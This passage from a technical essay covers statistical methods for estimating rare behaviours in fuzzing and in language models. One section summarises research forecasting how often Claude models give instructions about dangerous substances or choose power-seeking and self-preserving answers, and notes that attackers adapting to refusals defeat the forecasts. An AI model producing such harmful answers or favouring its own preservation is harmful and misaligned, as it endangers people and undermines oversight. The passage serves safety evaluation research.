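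One solution is to generate programs whose reachable code is known. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to build 100 parsers of about 100,000 lines each from random grammars, with some deliberately unreachable parts. They will fuzz each parser 100 times and check whether the true maximum coverage falls within the 90% confidence intervals of twelve estimators. They also plan a consistency check on 32 real programs. The estimators group tests into time intervals, usually of 15 minutes, and a reliable estimator should give much the same answer with intervals of an hour. They cite a study of mutation testing in which similar estimators failed this kind of check, which gives some reason for pessimism.

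Attanayake and colleagues propose a related experiment on a stopping rule under which testers keep fuzzing until f₁ has fallen to f₂ and only then trust the estimate. They will test whether guided and unguided fuzzing agree on the maximum at that point. Both papers are registered reports, which describe an experiment before the researchers run it, so they contain no results.

The stopping rule is easy to justify if all behaviours are equally likely. When each has appeared λ times on average, the numbers of behaviours seen never, once (f₁) and twice (f₂) are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. So f₁ and f₂ are equal when λ is 2, and the number of unseen behaviours is then only half of f₁. But if the program also has a thousand behaviours with a probability of one in a trillion each, f₁ and f₂ hardly change, and the rule misses all thousand. Supporters of the rule expect such cases to be uncommon in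 practice, though F1 has a probability of one in 4.3 billion.

### When the estimate is zero

After 10,000 random sequences, the gate's test will probably have taken almost every branch hundreds of times. If the coverage tool treats the approval check as a single decision, it has no separate branch for the exempt account. No branch has then appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate and the corrected estimate are both zero even though F1 is still present.

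An estimate of zero is nearly right for the generator's own inputs, but not for a company that regularly pays the exempt account. Böhme states that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, so they also support no conclusion about F3.

A zero can also hide more common faults. A fault that affects one sequence in 20,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. To avoid reporting zero, Lee and Böhme set the count of once-seen behaviours to 1 when it is 0, which gives an estimate of 1/n. This is sensible for measuring errors on a logarithmic scale, but 1/n is not a safe upper limit, because software with a failure probability of exactly 1/n has a 37% chance of passing n tests. When no behaviour has appeared exactly once, the 3/n bound is better to report.

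The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a behaviour. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that combines a secret with a guess and waits for a time that depends on the result. The program has one path but 65,536 possible waiting times. A tester who counted paths would see the only one in the first run and estimate zero from the second run on, while a tester who counted waiting times would probably see a new one in most of the first thousand runs.

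Similarly, if the label for each of the gate's sequences included the exact account numbers, almost every label would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. The summary of approvals and transfers that helps a fuzzer find F2 is a better label. If lost confirmations were rare in the test, the combination of approvals and transfers that reveals F2 might appear just once in 10,000 sequences. A developer who read the cases that appeared only once would then find the bug, even without a property that detects it.

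### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Species counts record only whether a behaviour appeared. A tester who can measure how close each input came to causing a failure can learn more. This is possible for a language model because the same query can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It may be one in a million for a query that looks safe in testing.

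Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For each query with elicitation probability p, they compute a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line. If 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

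ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, p's exponent goes from −6 to −4, shrinking in size by a third. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries.

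| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of up to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all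 the scores.

They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

The total risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The method can also forecast this total risk, but its forecasts from 1,000 queries are off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

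The forecast fails if real queries come from a different distribution than the test queries, a case Jones and colleagues did not study. This happens when an attacker adapts to the model's refusals. The forecast can also fail because the line is fitted to only ten points, which may not include any of the truly extreme queries.

The method doesn't work for a deterministic policy checker. Every input to the gate fails with probability exactly 0 or 1, so after 10,000 passes all the measured probabilities are zero and there is no line to fit. A developer could still use the method on the model in front of the gate, to forecast how often the model will propose a payment that the gate should refuse.

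### Forecasting the largest difference

Baez and colleagues apply extreme value theory to ordinary deterministic software, where the score is a quantity such as running time. Their fuzzer, DifFuzz, runs a program twice with the same public input but different secrets, much like the two-run test for leaks of the bank balance, and measures the difference in the number of instructions executed. A large difference means that an attacker who times the program might learn something about the secret. They use the theory to estimate how much larger the difference could get if the fuzzer kept running.

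They keep only the differences above a high threshold. If t is the amount by which a difference exceeds the threshold, the theory says that the chance of an excess of at most t is approximately

1 − (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is negative, the differences have a fixed maximum. When ξ is zero, they have no maximum, but large ones become exponentially rarer. When ξ is positive, very large differences remain fairly likely, and the method declines to forecast beyond the largest one already seen.

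One example is a password check in the Apache library WSS4J, which compares characters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. After 3,226 runs, the largest difference was 69 instructions. The forecast for the next 20,000 runs was 73, with a 95% interval of 48 to 99, and the actual maximum was 96. The forecast for the next 1,000 runs was much less accurate. It was 43, below the 69 already observed, and the actual maximum was 84.

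In all nine tests of larger Java libraries, the average forecast was too high, by 33% to 207%. Baez and colleagues conclude that the method does not underestimate the worst case, but this holds only for those libraries. In six of their 14 smaller benchmarks, the average forecast was too low, by 3% to 19%.

The paper acknowledges that its forecast concerns what the current campaign would find, not the worst the program can do. The samples also depend on each other because the fuzzer is guided. The paper resamples blocks of consecutive runs to correct for this, but that only partly solves the problem. The method also becomes less effective as the score gets coarser. With a pass or fail result, it could at most model the waiting time between failures, which does not help before the first failure.

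A deeper problem with using either forecast to check a safety invariant is that extreme value theory assumes the pattern among large values continues among larger ones. Rushby's objection that software does not behave continuously therefore applies fully here, though it has little force against the 3/n bound. A tester could record the total spent in each of the gate's random sequences and forecast the largest total in a million more. But the correct spending check and the faulty one that leaves out the new payment make identical decisions until a payment would take the total past $10,000. If every recorded sequence stayed below that, the forecast would be the same for both gates.
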